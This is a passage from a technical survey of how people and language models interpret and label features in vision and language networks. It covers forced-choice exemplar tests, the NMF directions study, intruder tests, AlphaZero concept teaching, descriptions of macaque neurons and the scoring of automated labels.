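A similar pattern appeared within a single network during training. The network's average score was above chance before training began, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people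 to recognise.

### Neurons compared with cleaner directions

These experiments mostly used single neurons or channels, which are often polysemantic. If nine example images show two unrelated things, a participant may do badly because the feature has no single meaning, and better examples would not help. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) separated this problem from that of poor examples by comparing neurons with directions that should have a clearer meaning. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and the study was published in a journal in 2026.

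The team found the directions with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation, which has a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder. If each row of $A$ contains a layer's activations for one image, the method looks for two matrices without negative entries whose product is close to $A$:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\ D \ge 0} \lVert A - ZD^{T} \rVert_F$$

The columns of $D$ are the new directions, and $Z$ contains how strongly each image activates them. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, found ten directions in the layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This gave 80 matched pairs of neurons and directions in each of two networks. The directions influenced the networks' classifications at least as much as the neurons did.

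| Experiment | Network | Directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: original test | ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II: weak images matched by category | ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III: weak images matched by category | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People did better with the directions than with neurons in all three experiments, so part of the difficulty in earlier studies came from trying to explain neurons. Choosing between directions and neurons can also change which network looks more interpretable. Participants did better with ResNet-50 than with VGG16 when they saw directions, but there was no significant difference between the two networks when they saw neurons.

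Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, also found neurons harder to interpret than another set of directions, the principal components of a network's activations. However, an exploratory comparison using the automated test had shown no systematic difference between a vision network's own units and sparse autoencoder features. The results may conflict because the studies found directions in different ways, or because human judgement differs from the similarity program's. Better directions make an exemplar display more coherent, but a feature for dogs and a feature for dogs on grass can still share the same nine exemplars.

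### Right answers by elimination

Colin and colleagues changed the weak images in Experiments II and III because they had noticed a shortcut in the task. In one trial, it was easier to see that the feature was unrelated to monkeys than to see what it responded to. If the weak images and one of the queries all show monkeys, a participant can choose the other query without knowing what the feature responds to.

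To make the task harder, the researchers looked for weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from closely related categories. If the strongly activating images showed several kinds of fish, for instance, they looked for fish that did not activate the feature. After inspecting the trials, they concluded that this had only partly worked. A feature that responds to fish scales will respond to nearly all fish, so there may be few suitable images.

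Members of the same team later measured how accurately people could answer by elimination alone. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test but replaced the nine strong images with images from the middle of the feature's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These show little or nothing about what activates the feature. The weak images and the queries stayed the same, so anyone who relied on the strong images should have scored 50%.

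For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, which has a different design, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results were significantly above chance. The earlier scores were therefore inflated by different amounts for different networks.

Colin and colleagues argue that measuring scores against the new baselines can reverse comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32's is about 26 points above its own.

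Subtraction may not be the right correction, though, because elimination helps only in trials that a participant would otherwise have got wrong. As a rough model, suppose participants recognise the pattern in a share $u$ of trials and always answer those correctly. In the rest, they are right as often as in the control run, a proportion $b$. Their total accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = u + (1-u)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

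With $b = 0.5$, participants would have recognised the pattern in 66% of trials for ResNet-50 and 60% for ViT-B/32. With the measured baselines, the figures are 57.5% and 56.9%. These figures are nearly tied, so there is stronger evidence that the scores were inflated than that the ranking was reversed.

The flaw also makes the benefit of weak images in the 2020 study harder to interpret. Weak images may have helped participants understand the feature, but they also let participants answer by elimination. Elimination could also explain some of the advantage of natural images, since a photograph of a monkey is easier to match with another monkey than a synthetic image is. It can't explain all of that advantage, because natural images still led by 73% to about 65% when participants saw one strong image and no weak ones, which left them nothing to eliminate.

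Knowing what a feature ignores is of some use, but the images in a dataset that produce the weakest response usually rule out few wrong interpretations. The motorway image in the example of the dogs on grass is one such case.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The same 2026 study introduced two tasks that had no wrong option to eliminate. In both tasks, participants saw one synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph.

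In the pointing task, participants also saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on how the activation at that spot compares with the rest of the heatmap. Let $p$ be the proportion of the heatmap with activation no higher than at the clicked spot, and let $p_\mu$ be the same proportion for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

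If 70% of the photograph has below-average activation, then $p_\mu = 0.7$. A click on a spot that is more active than 85% of the photograph scores 0.75, and a click on one that is more active than only 35% scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 always means that the clicked spot has average activation, but random clicks on this photograph would score 0.4 on average.

In the description task, participants wrote one sentence about what the feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the sentences in two ways:

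- Plausibility is how well the sentence matches the exemplars. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, compares it with a small crop around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19, and actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.
- Agreement is how similar different participants' sentences about the same feature are, according to a language model that compares meanings.

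The team tested sparse autoencoder features from six networks, all of a type called vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table shows median scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100, and average confidence:

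| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four networks that learned without category labels, even though those networks are more widely useful. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same pattern with the pointing task. The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. People did better with features active in one small area than with features spread over much of the image. With only six networks, though, some other difference between them could explain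 the scores.

The pointing task is an improvement because participants have to apply what they learned to a new photograph. However, the heatmaps used to score their clicks are estimates. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, every network's score fell by between 6 and 14 points, although the ranking stayed broadly the same. People who just click on the main object may also score fairly well, as the simple guessing rules did in the 2021 study.

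The instructions also ask where the feature is, so participants know that it is present. A person can therefore score well by knowing where to look, even if they don't know when the feature will respond. For example, someone who believes that the dog detector responds only to dogs on grass would still click on a dog on a sofa and get a high score.

### Confident but wrong descriptions

DINOv2 had the highest average confidence of the six networks, but it came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. The networks' average confidence differed little, ranging from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. Confidence was a poor guide to how well people had understood the features, with a correlation of 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

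The researchers distinguish between failures caused by ambiguous features and failures caused by misreading. People tend to disagree about an ambiguous feature and report low confidence. When they misread a feature, they may be very sure of a description that fits the images poorly. Colin and colleagues show examples of features that participants named confidently but inaccurately, and of others that they named accurately but with little confidence. Someone checking an AI system might ask for help with an ambiguous feature, but would have no obvious reason to question a confident misreading.

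Confidence was a better indicator of accuracy in the forced-choice test. In the 2023 study, participants who saw natural exemplars were right more often when they gave the highest confidence rating than when they gave the lowest, for almost all of the networks. The tests probably differed because participants in the forced-choice test only had to choose between two photographs. They could be confident that one looked more like the exemplars, and be right, without knowing why.

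Plausibility scores can identify descriptions that don't fit the exemplars, but they probably miss many confident mistakes, because they compare a description with the same exemplars the participant saw. If all nine photographs show a dog on a lawn, "a dog on grass" will score well, even if the feature responds to dogs anywhere. Cropping the photographs around the most active spot reduces this problem, but a crop of a dog often includes some grass. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct way to check a description against a feature in these networks.

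Agreement among participants also does not show that they have identified what the feature responds to. Participants who see nine similar photographs may all notice the same shared attribute even though the feature does not respond to it, just as three annotators could all write "zebra crossing" for a feature that responds to stripes.

### Activations between the extremes

The forced-choice test usually covers a tiny part of a feature's range. In the 2023 study, the researchers prepared 20 trials for each feature. They reserved the 180 images that activated the feature most strongly as references and used the next 20 as strong queries. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so every strong query came from the top 0.02%.

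Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the test harder for two of their networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with captions. They kept the same kind of exemplars but chose queries with less extreme activations:

| Difficulty | Position of the strong query | Images with stronger activation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 181st to 200th | fewer than 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | about 12,800 |
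| Hard | 95th percentile | about 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | about 192,000 |

Accuracy fell sharply from easy to medium queries, even though a query at the 99th percentile still activates the feature more strongly than 99% of images do. With synthetic images, participants were close to chance. Accuracy fell again as the queries moved further from the extremes. Features that were easy in the original test did not reliably stay easy, so a good score at the top of the range is a poor guide to how well people understand a feature at other activation levels.

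The harder test would arguably be unfair if a feature responded to one thing at the top of its range and something else in the middle, because the exemplars would contain no information about the middle and nobody could do well. For a sample of features, the researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tailed off smoothly, with no separate group of images that produced very strong activations. They took this as a sign that each feature behaves the same way throughout its range. But activations can decline smoothly while their cause changes, as with the text feature that responds strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to "shuttled". In that case, an overseer who sees only the top images has an even less reliable picture of the feature.

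Another possibility is that the participants understood the feature but couldn't judge small differences in strength. For instance, if two photographs both contain some fur, it may be hard to see which contains more of what the feature responds to. The results don't show whether participants had this difficulty or had the wrong idea of the feature. Either way, they were much worse at predicting ordinary activations than their scores in the easy test suggested.

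Participants can also get a perfect score on the easy test with a wrong idea of what the feature responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel mention a feature that responds to feathers, and its example images would probably all show birds. A participant who thought it responded to beaks, or to birds against a blue sky, would still choose a bird over a lorry every time. The problem would remain if the participant read a description instead of seeing images, because "birds" would lead to the same choice.

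A better query pair would yield different predictions under different plausible interpretations. If the examples show dogs on grass, the researcher could show a dog on a sofa and an empty lawn. The easy test would use neither image, because neither produces an extreme response in the dog detector.

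## Experiments on whether words can replace the examples

The fairest way to compare examples with labels is to give people the same task with each and keep everything else the same. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) did this in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, using groups of photographs that neural networks had formed without human labels. People did nearly as well with one format as with the other overall, but examples were clearly better for some of the hardest groups and labels were clearly better for others.

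### One task with pictures or words

The groups came from two networks, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa sorts photographs into 3,000 groups while it trains. MoCo does not form groups, so the researchers clustered its activations into 3,000 groups. The same test would work for a feature if researchers grouped the images that activate it above some threshold.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw ten images from a group and picked which of two new images fitted it better. Only one of the two belonged to the group. In another version, workers chose between the same two images after reading a short description instead. They could do only one of these tasks per group per day, so that they had to rely on the words and couldn't learn the group from its test images.

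Let $\hat{X}_c$ be the ten examples from group $X_c$, $x_0$ the new image that belongs to it and $x_1$ the one that doesn't. A coin flip $z$, either 0 or 1, decides their order. The worker's answer $h$ is 0 for the first image and 1 for the second. Learnability is the average accuracy with examples:

$$C(X_c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,z = h(\hat{X}_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\,\big]$$

Describability is the average accuracy with a description $D_c$:

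$$C(X_c, D_c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,z = h(D_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\,\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. A low describability score can mean either that the group has no clear meaning or that the writer described it badly.

The researchers first tried 20 ordinary ImageNet categories, using each category's name as its description. Workers were right 99.0% of the time with examples and 95.6% with names. They may not have known some of the names, since ImageNet includes many dog breeds that few people could picture.

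The networks' own groups had no names, so people wrote short descriptions. To see how the results depended on the kind of group, the researchers measured its purity, or how closely it matched a single ImageNet category:

$$\Pi(X_c) = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the group's labels across the 1,000 categories. It is zero if all the images share a label, which gives a purity of 1. An even spread over ten categories gives a purity of about 0.67. The least pure groups in the test had a purity of 0.3 to 0.4, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 60 to 130 categories.

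The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The averages weight all seven purity ranges equally.

| Groups | Ten examples | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, least pure | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| SeLa, average | 94.2 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| MoCo, least pure | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo, average | 96.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Examples and human descriptions were within three percentage points of each other except in the least pure groups, where descriptions led by 12 points for SeLa and examples led by about 11 for MoCo.

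Many of the least pure groups consisted of blurry or grainy photographs. Laina and colleagues give this as a case in which words work better than examples. A viewer shown ten blurry pictures of unrelated things may look for a shared subject, whereas the description "low quality photo" makes the pattern obvious. Words do worse when a group is a mixture, because a short description may cover only part of it, while a viewer with ten examples can still match a new image to whichever one it resembles.

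Each purity range contained only ten groups, so a few of them could determine the result. If good descriptions raised three groups from chance to a perfect score, the average would rise by 15 points, which is more than the gap for SeLa.

The researchers drew the examples at random from the group, so they were better than those in a typical feature display and avoided the selection problem of the dogs on grass. A random sample probably also helps people who describe the group in words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a skewed sample would harm examples or descriptions more.

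The automatic descriptions came from a program that captions every photograph in a group and keeps the caption most like the others in the group and least like those of other groups. Laina and colleagues also used these captions to compare words with pictures without human judges. They entered each SeLa group's caption into an image search engine and checked whether SeLa matched the resulting images to that group more strongly than images found for other groups. It did so 91.2% of the time, compared with 86.0% when the researchers searched with the group's most representative photograph. The search engine may have handled text better than pictures. The score fell to 89.5% when the program chose captions without comparing them with those of other groups.

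### Groups that look alike

In the tests with people, the wrong answer was a random photograph from outside the group, and a rough idea of the group is enough to reject most of those. When the wrong answer came from the most similar other group instead, accuracy with examples fell to between 55% and 75%. For MoCo groups with a purity of 0.7 to 0.8, it fell from 100% to 63.5%. Workers who had made no mistakes on the easier test evidently had only a rough idea of what set each group apart.

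The groups themselves were part of the problem. There were three times as many groups as ImageNet has categories, so the networks had probably split some natural categories into pieces that people can't tell apart. Other pieces were visibly different. For example, SeLa had separate groups for indoor and beach volleyball, and for portraits and full-body pictures of snow leopards. The automatic captions captured both differences.

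Laina and colleagues ran the harder version only with examples, although a description might have helped most there. Someone who reads "beach volleyball" knows which difference matters without having to notice the sand in ten photographs. But the vaguer description "volleyball" would not help the reader choose, because it fits both groups equally well.

### Recognising a pattern without naming it

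Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that people may be able to recognise what a feature responds to even when they would struggle to describe it. They object to judging a feature by the quality of its label, because this assumes that its meaning fits into a short phrase. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't.

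They measure this with an intruder test:

1. Choose one of ten bands of activation strength and take four passages from it, each 32 tokens long.
2. Add an intruder, a passage on which this feature is inactive but other features are active.
3. Highlight the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. Ask a person or a language model to find the intruder.

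Random guessing is correct 20% of the time. All four activating passages come from the same band of activation strength, so the test can show whether a feature's weak activations make as much sense as its strong ones.

Paulo and Belrose tested 56 sparse autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. People averaged 65% accuracy overall and 78% at the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, 65% accuracy means they recognised it in about 56% of trials.

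Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores across features had a correlation of 0.85 with people's scores, although people usually scored higher. Two common scores that depend on written labels correlated less strongly with people's scores, at 0.50 and 0.69. A feature can therefore have a poor label score even though people recognise its examples, but the tasks also differ in other ways that would lower the correlation.

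Examples of different strength do not seem to be interchangeable. In a variation on the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but it found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong example showed the pattern most clearly, so it looked like the one that belonged.

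The main weakness of the human results is that the authors did the rating themselves. They knew how such features tend to behave, and they could have learned individual features during the trials, since each came up 10 to 20 times on average, though in shuffled order. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.87 on a set of 40 features with three to five trials each, but two specialists may agree more than two members of the public would.

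A correct answer also doesn't show that the rater chose without using words. Someone who reads four passages about court cases and one about cooking may silently think "court cases" before choosing. To show that a feature can be understood but not described, researchers would need to find one that people recognise from examples but not from any description, including their own.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five top-activating images for each of two features, one for bare branches and one for water. They named each concept and then predicted activations. This is the right kind of data for testing whether words can replace examples, but the researchers removed the most relevant responses, which came from people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Those responses could have shown whether someone who can't name a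 feature can still predict its activations.

### When a simple shared attribute is enough

A feature can pass the intruder test because its examples share something very simple. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the test to a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 141 features and found the intruder at least half the time for 17 of them. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was slightly more accurate than Claude across all trials (36.3% against 34.3%), and 16 of the same 17 features also passed with this rule.

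Claude separately wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, which the researchers turned into a prediction and checked against a protein database. For example, a feature described as "zinc-coordination residues" should fire unusually often on amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place. Every claim about the type of amino acid held up, but claims about its surroundings held up in only 11 of 16 testable cases. A reader who trusted the labels would therefore have misunderstood some features, even though those features' examples had been judged coherent.

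Conversely, one feature failed the intruder test with a score of 42%, but its description as a zinc feature matched the database. The description captured a pattern that the judge had often missed in the examples. However, no people took the test, and Claude was prompted to start from the type of amino acid, which may explain why it mostly ignored everything else.

### Chess concepts without labels

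Some concepts have no known label. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that taught itself to play better than any human. They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, using only example positions and AlphaZero's moves.

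The researchers represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations. In any position, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations at step $t$ of the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ those at the same step of a worse one. The method finds a direction with few nonzero entries that is at least as strong throughout the preferred continuation:

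$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Other positions that meet the same condition serve as examples of the concept. The researchers kept a concept only if its examples helped an early version of AlphaZero improve and if it fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. They rejected more than 97% of the candidates.

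Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's preferred play for those puzzles and then tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

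Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3 given that mix of gains and losses. The average gain is still more than twice the larger error, but the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

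The study also lacked two control groups that would have helped to explain the gains. The first would have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without it, the study can't rule out that the grandmasters only learned to look for strange moves, whatever the concept. The researchers consider this less likely, because players at that level routinely search for unusual ideas. They did test random positions when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, and these helped it much less than examples of the concept did. Without a second group that received written descriptions, the study also can't show that examples taught the concepts better than words would have.

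One concept shows why words might not be able to replace the examples. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square that the grandmaster had chosen straight away. The seemingly pointless detour works because the pawn's advance weakens the black king, so White can later sacrifice the queen. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Yet the grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe another concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

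The grandmasters may have learned something that nobody has managed to put into words. Alternatively, a label may be hard to find because the positions have nothing more specific in common than moves that break the usual principles of chess. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing each grandmaster on new puzzles from the concepts they studied and on equally unusual puzzles from other concepts.

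Other evidence from chess suggests that human vocabulary describes some parts of a network better than others. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. Labels from chess books may therefore describe the deeper layers poorly, though new descriptions wouldn't necessarily fail too.

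### Turning descriptions back into images

If a description preserves what matters in a set of examples, someone should be able to create new examples from the description alone. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* with neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They studied 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area that responds to things like edges, and 205 in V4, which responds to more complex combinations of shape, colour and texture.

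The researchers tested the new images on a digital twin instead of showing them to monkeys. The twin is a network trained on recordings from the animals to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. For each neuron, the twin ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by predicted response. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed paragraph about each of the top 15 and then condensed the paragraphs into a short description of what the neuron responds to. An image generator produced new pictures from that description, and a program shifted, rotated and resized them to find the arrangement with the strongest predicted response.

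For most neurons, at least one of the new images produced a very strong response. Some images can push a neuron's activity below its normal level, and for neurons where this happens, the team described the 15 least activating images in the same way. The table shows the share of neurons for which the best generated image passed each threshold, and the share for random photographs after the same shifting and resizing.

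| Area | Response compared with natural images | Generated from description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4 | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

This is strong evidence that the descriptions captured something the neurons respond to. But about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above the 95th percentile, so an image can pass without coming close to the top 15. The researchers also kept only the neurons that the twin predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The models that wrote the descriptions, generated the images and predicted the responses had all learned from similar photographs, so their outputs may match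 one another better than they match a real neuron's responses. The random photographs control for some of this shared bias, but they don't test whether the descriptions would work for very different kinds of images.

A description that is too narrow, such as "dogs on grass" for the dog detector, can also pass this test, because the test checks whether images that fit the description activate the neuron but not whether other images do too.

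The words also lost information, often failing to specify where a pattern should appear, how large it should be or which way it should point. The search over positions made up for this. Lad and colleagues also compared every pair of neurons in several ways, including by their activity, top images and descriptions. In V4, similarity in activity had a 0.52 correlation with the visual similarity of the top images, but only 0.36 with the similarity of the descriptions. In V1, the figures were 0.62 and 0.23. Words may be a poor fit for the precise angles and spacings that V1 neurons respond to, although better models might describe or draw them more accurately.

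Gemini was instructed to use concrete visual terms. For one type of neuron, the prompt gave "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" as a better label than "an eye". The detail probably helped, because a label such as "eye" would suggest that the neuron ignores other glossy spheres. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about labels of two or three words.

### New words for a model's concepts

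If everyday words fit a feature badly, people could invent better ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should do this for concepts that models have and people lack. They accept that a long enough description might explain any concept, but say such a description would be too cumbersome to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words such as "houseboat".

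They also think a new word would guard against confirmation bias. If researchers call a neuron the "sentiment neuron", readers will assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. The name "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind them that the two may differ. The worry is reasonable, because people sometimes name features confidently and wrongly. But readers can't tell from an unfamiliar name how the concepts differ, and they would still need examples or a description to learn what it means.

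Some labels are poor even though a good word already exists. Meng and colleagues found a feature that Neuronpedia, the public catalogue, labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the token that activates it most is always "forever". Another feature, labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", responds most strongly to the word "lively". In both cases, examples would immediately show the exact word, while the label suggests a much wider range of inputs.

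In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. The training data paired requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" with responses that had some property, such as flattery or brevity. They then asked the model what the word meant, had a stronger model summarise its answers, and replaced the word with the summary to see whether the summary had the same effect.

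They scored each version by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour (0%) and the training examples (100%). The averages cover seven concepts:

| What the request contained | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description in ordinary words | 83% |
| The first synonym the model suggested | 25% |
| The best synonym it suggested | 39% |

Ordinary language could therefore reproduce most of the new word's effect, but rarely in one word. One exception was a concept that made the model say "like" more often, where the long description closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the new word. The single-word results may understate what one word can do, because the model chose the synonyms. For flattery, it suggested words such as "unmatched" and "unrivaled", but the more obvious "flattering" might have done much better.

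The researchers also tried examples in place of the new word. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemma did far worse than with the new word, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well. In another experiment, five examples were enough to teach Gemma to give short answers or answers with more numbers. When the goal was answers that a stronger model would consider more probable, five examples succeeded only 28% of the time, compared with 67% for a new word. However, the new word had the advantage of being trained on many more than five examples. The results suggest that a few examples can convey a simple pattern but not a subtle one, at least to a small model.

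A label can work well for a language model and still mislead a human reader, so a test that uses a language model may not show whether people would understand the label. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to mean single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which a person would be unlikely to read as "brief". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

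## Measurements of how well written labels match features

A label should help its reader predict when a feature will activate. Researchers score a label by comparing the network's real activations with predictions made from the label, usually by a language model. They use language models because a large autoencoder has far more features than people could check. The score also depends on the test inputs, and several common ways of choosing them give top scores to labels that are much too broad.

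### Five ways to score a label

Researchers use five main kinds of test:

- Simulation: a language model reads the label and guesses how active the feature is on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between its guesses and the real activations.
- Detection: the model reads a shuffled set of passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: some passages have the active tokens highlighted, and others have random tokens highlighted. The model decides which highlights fit the label, so a label that gives only the general topic won't help much.
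- Correlation over the whole activation range: people or a model decide whether each input fits the label, and researchers correlate the answers with the activations. The inputs include many on which the feature is weak or inactive.
- Intervention: researchers change the feature's activation and check whether the network's output changes as the label implies.

Only the intervention test concerns what the feature does to the output. The other tests concern which inputs activate it.

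### Dalmatians and dogs

Suppose a probe dataset of 50,000 photographs includes 1,000 dogs, of which 100 are Dalmatians. A feature activates equally strongly on all the Dalmatians and on nothing else. Someone looks at nine exemplars and writes the label "dogs". A second person checks the label against the same nine photographs and agrees that each one shows a dog. The label gets a perfect score, and would get the same score if the check used all 100 Dalmatians, even though only 10% of the dog photographs activate the feature.

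Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the feature and $C$ the set that fits the label. Three common scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. Correlation uses the activations themselves. If $a_i$ is the activation on input $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the input fits the label and 0 if it doesn't, then

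$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are averages and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are standard deviations. The table compares four labels for the Dalmatian feature, assuming that 20 photographs show Dalmatian puppies and 10,000 show animals. Accuracy is the share of all 50,000 photographs for which the label correctly predicts whether the feature activates.

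| Label | Photographs that fit | Recall | Precision | Overlap | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian puppies | 20 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0.45 | 99.8% |
| Dalmatians | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Dogs | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 | 98.2% |
| Animals | 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.09 | 80.2% |

A test that uses only activating images measures recall, which is perfect even for a label as broad as "animals". The label "dogs" has high accuracy because most photographs contain no dog and don't activate the feature, so the label counts as correct for those photographs.

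Adding inactive inputs helps expose an overly broad label only if some of them fit the label. Suppose a feature for Dalmatians is labeled "dogs", and a detection test uses ten Dalmatians and ten random photographs that don't activate the feature. There is an 83% chance that none of the random photographs shows a dog, in which case the label gets a perfect score. If the ten inactive photographs show poodles and terriers instead, the label fits all 20 photographs and the score drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

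### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored the labels by simulation. For each neuron, the test used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed how a half-wrong label could pass this test. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that the test includes one is about 0.5%.

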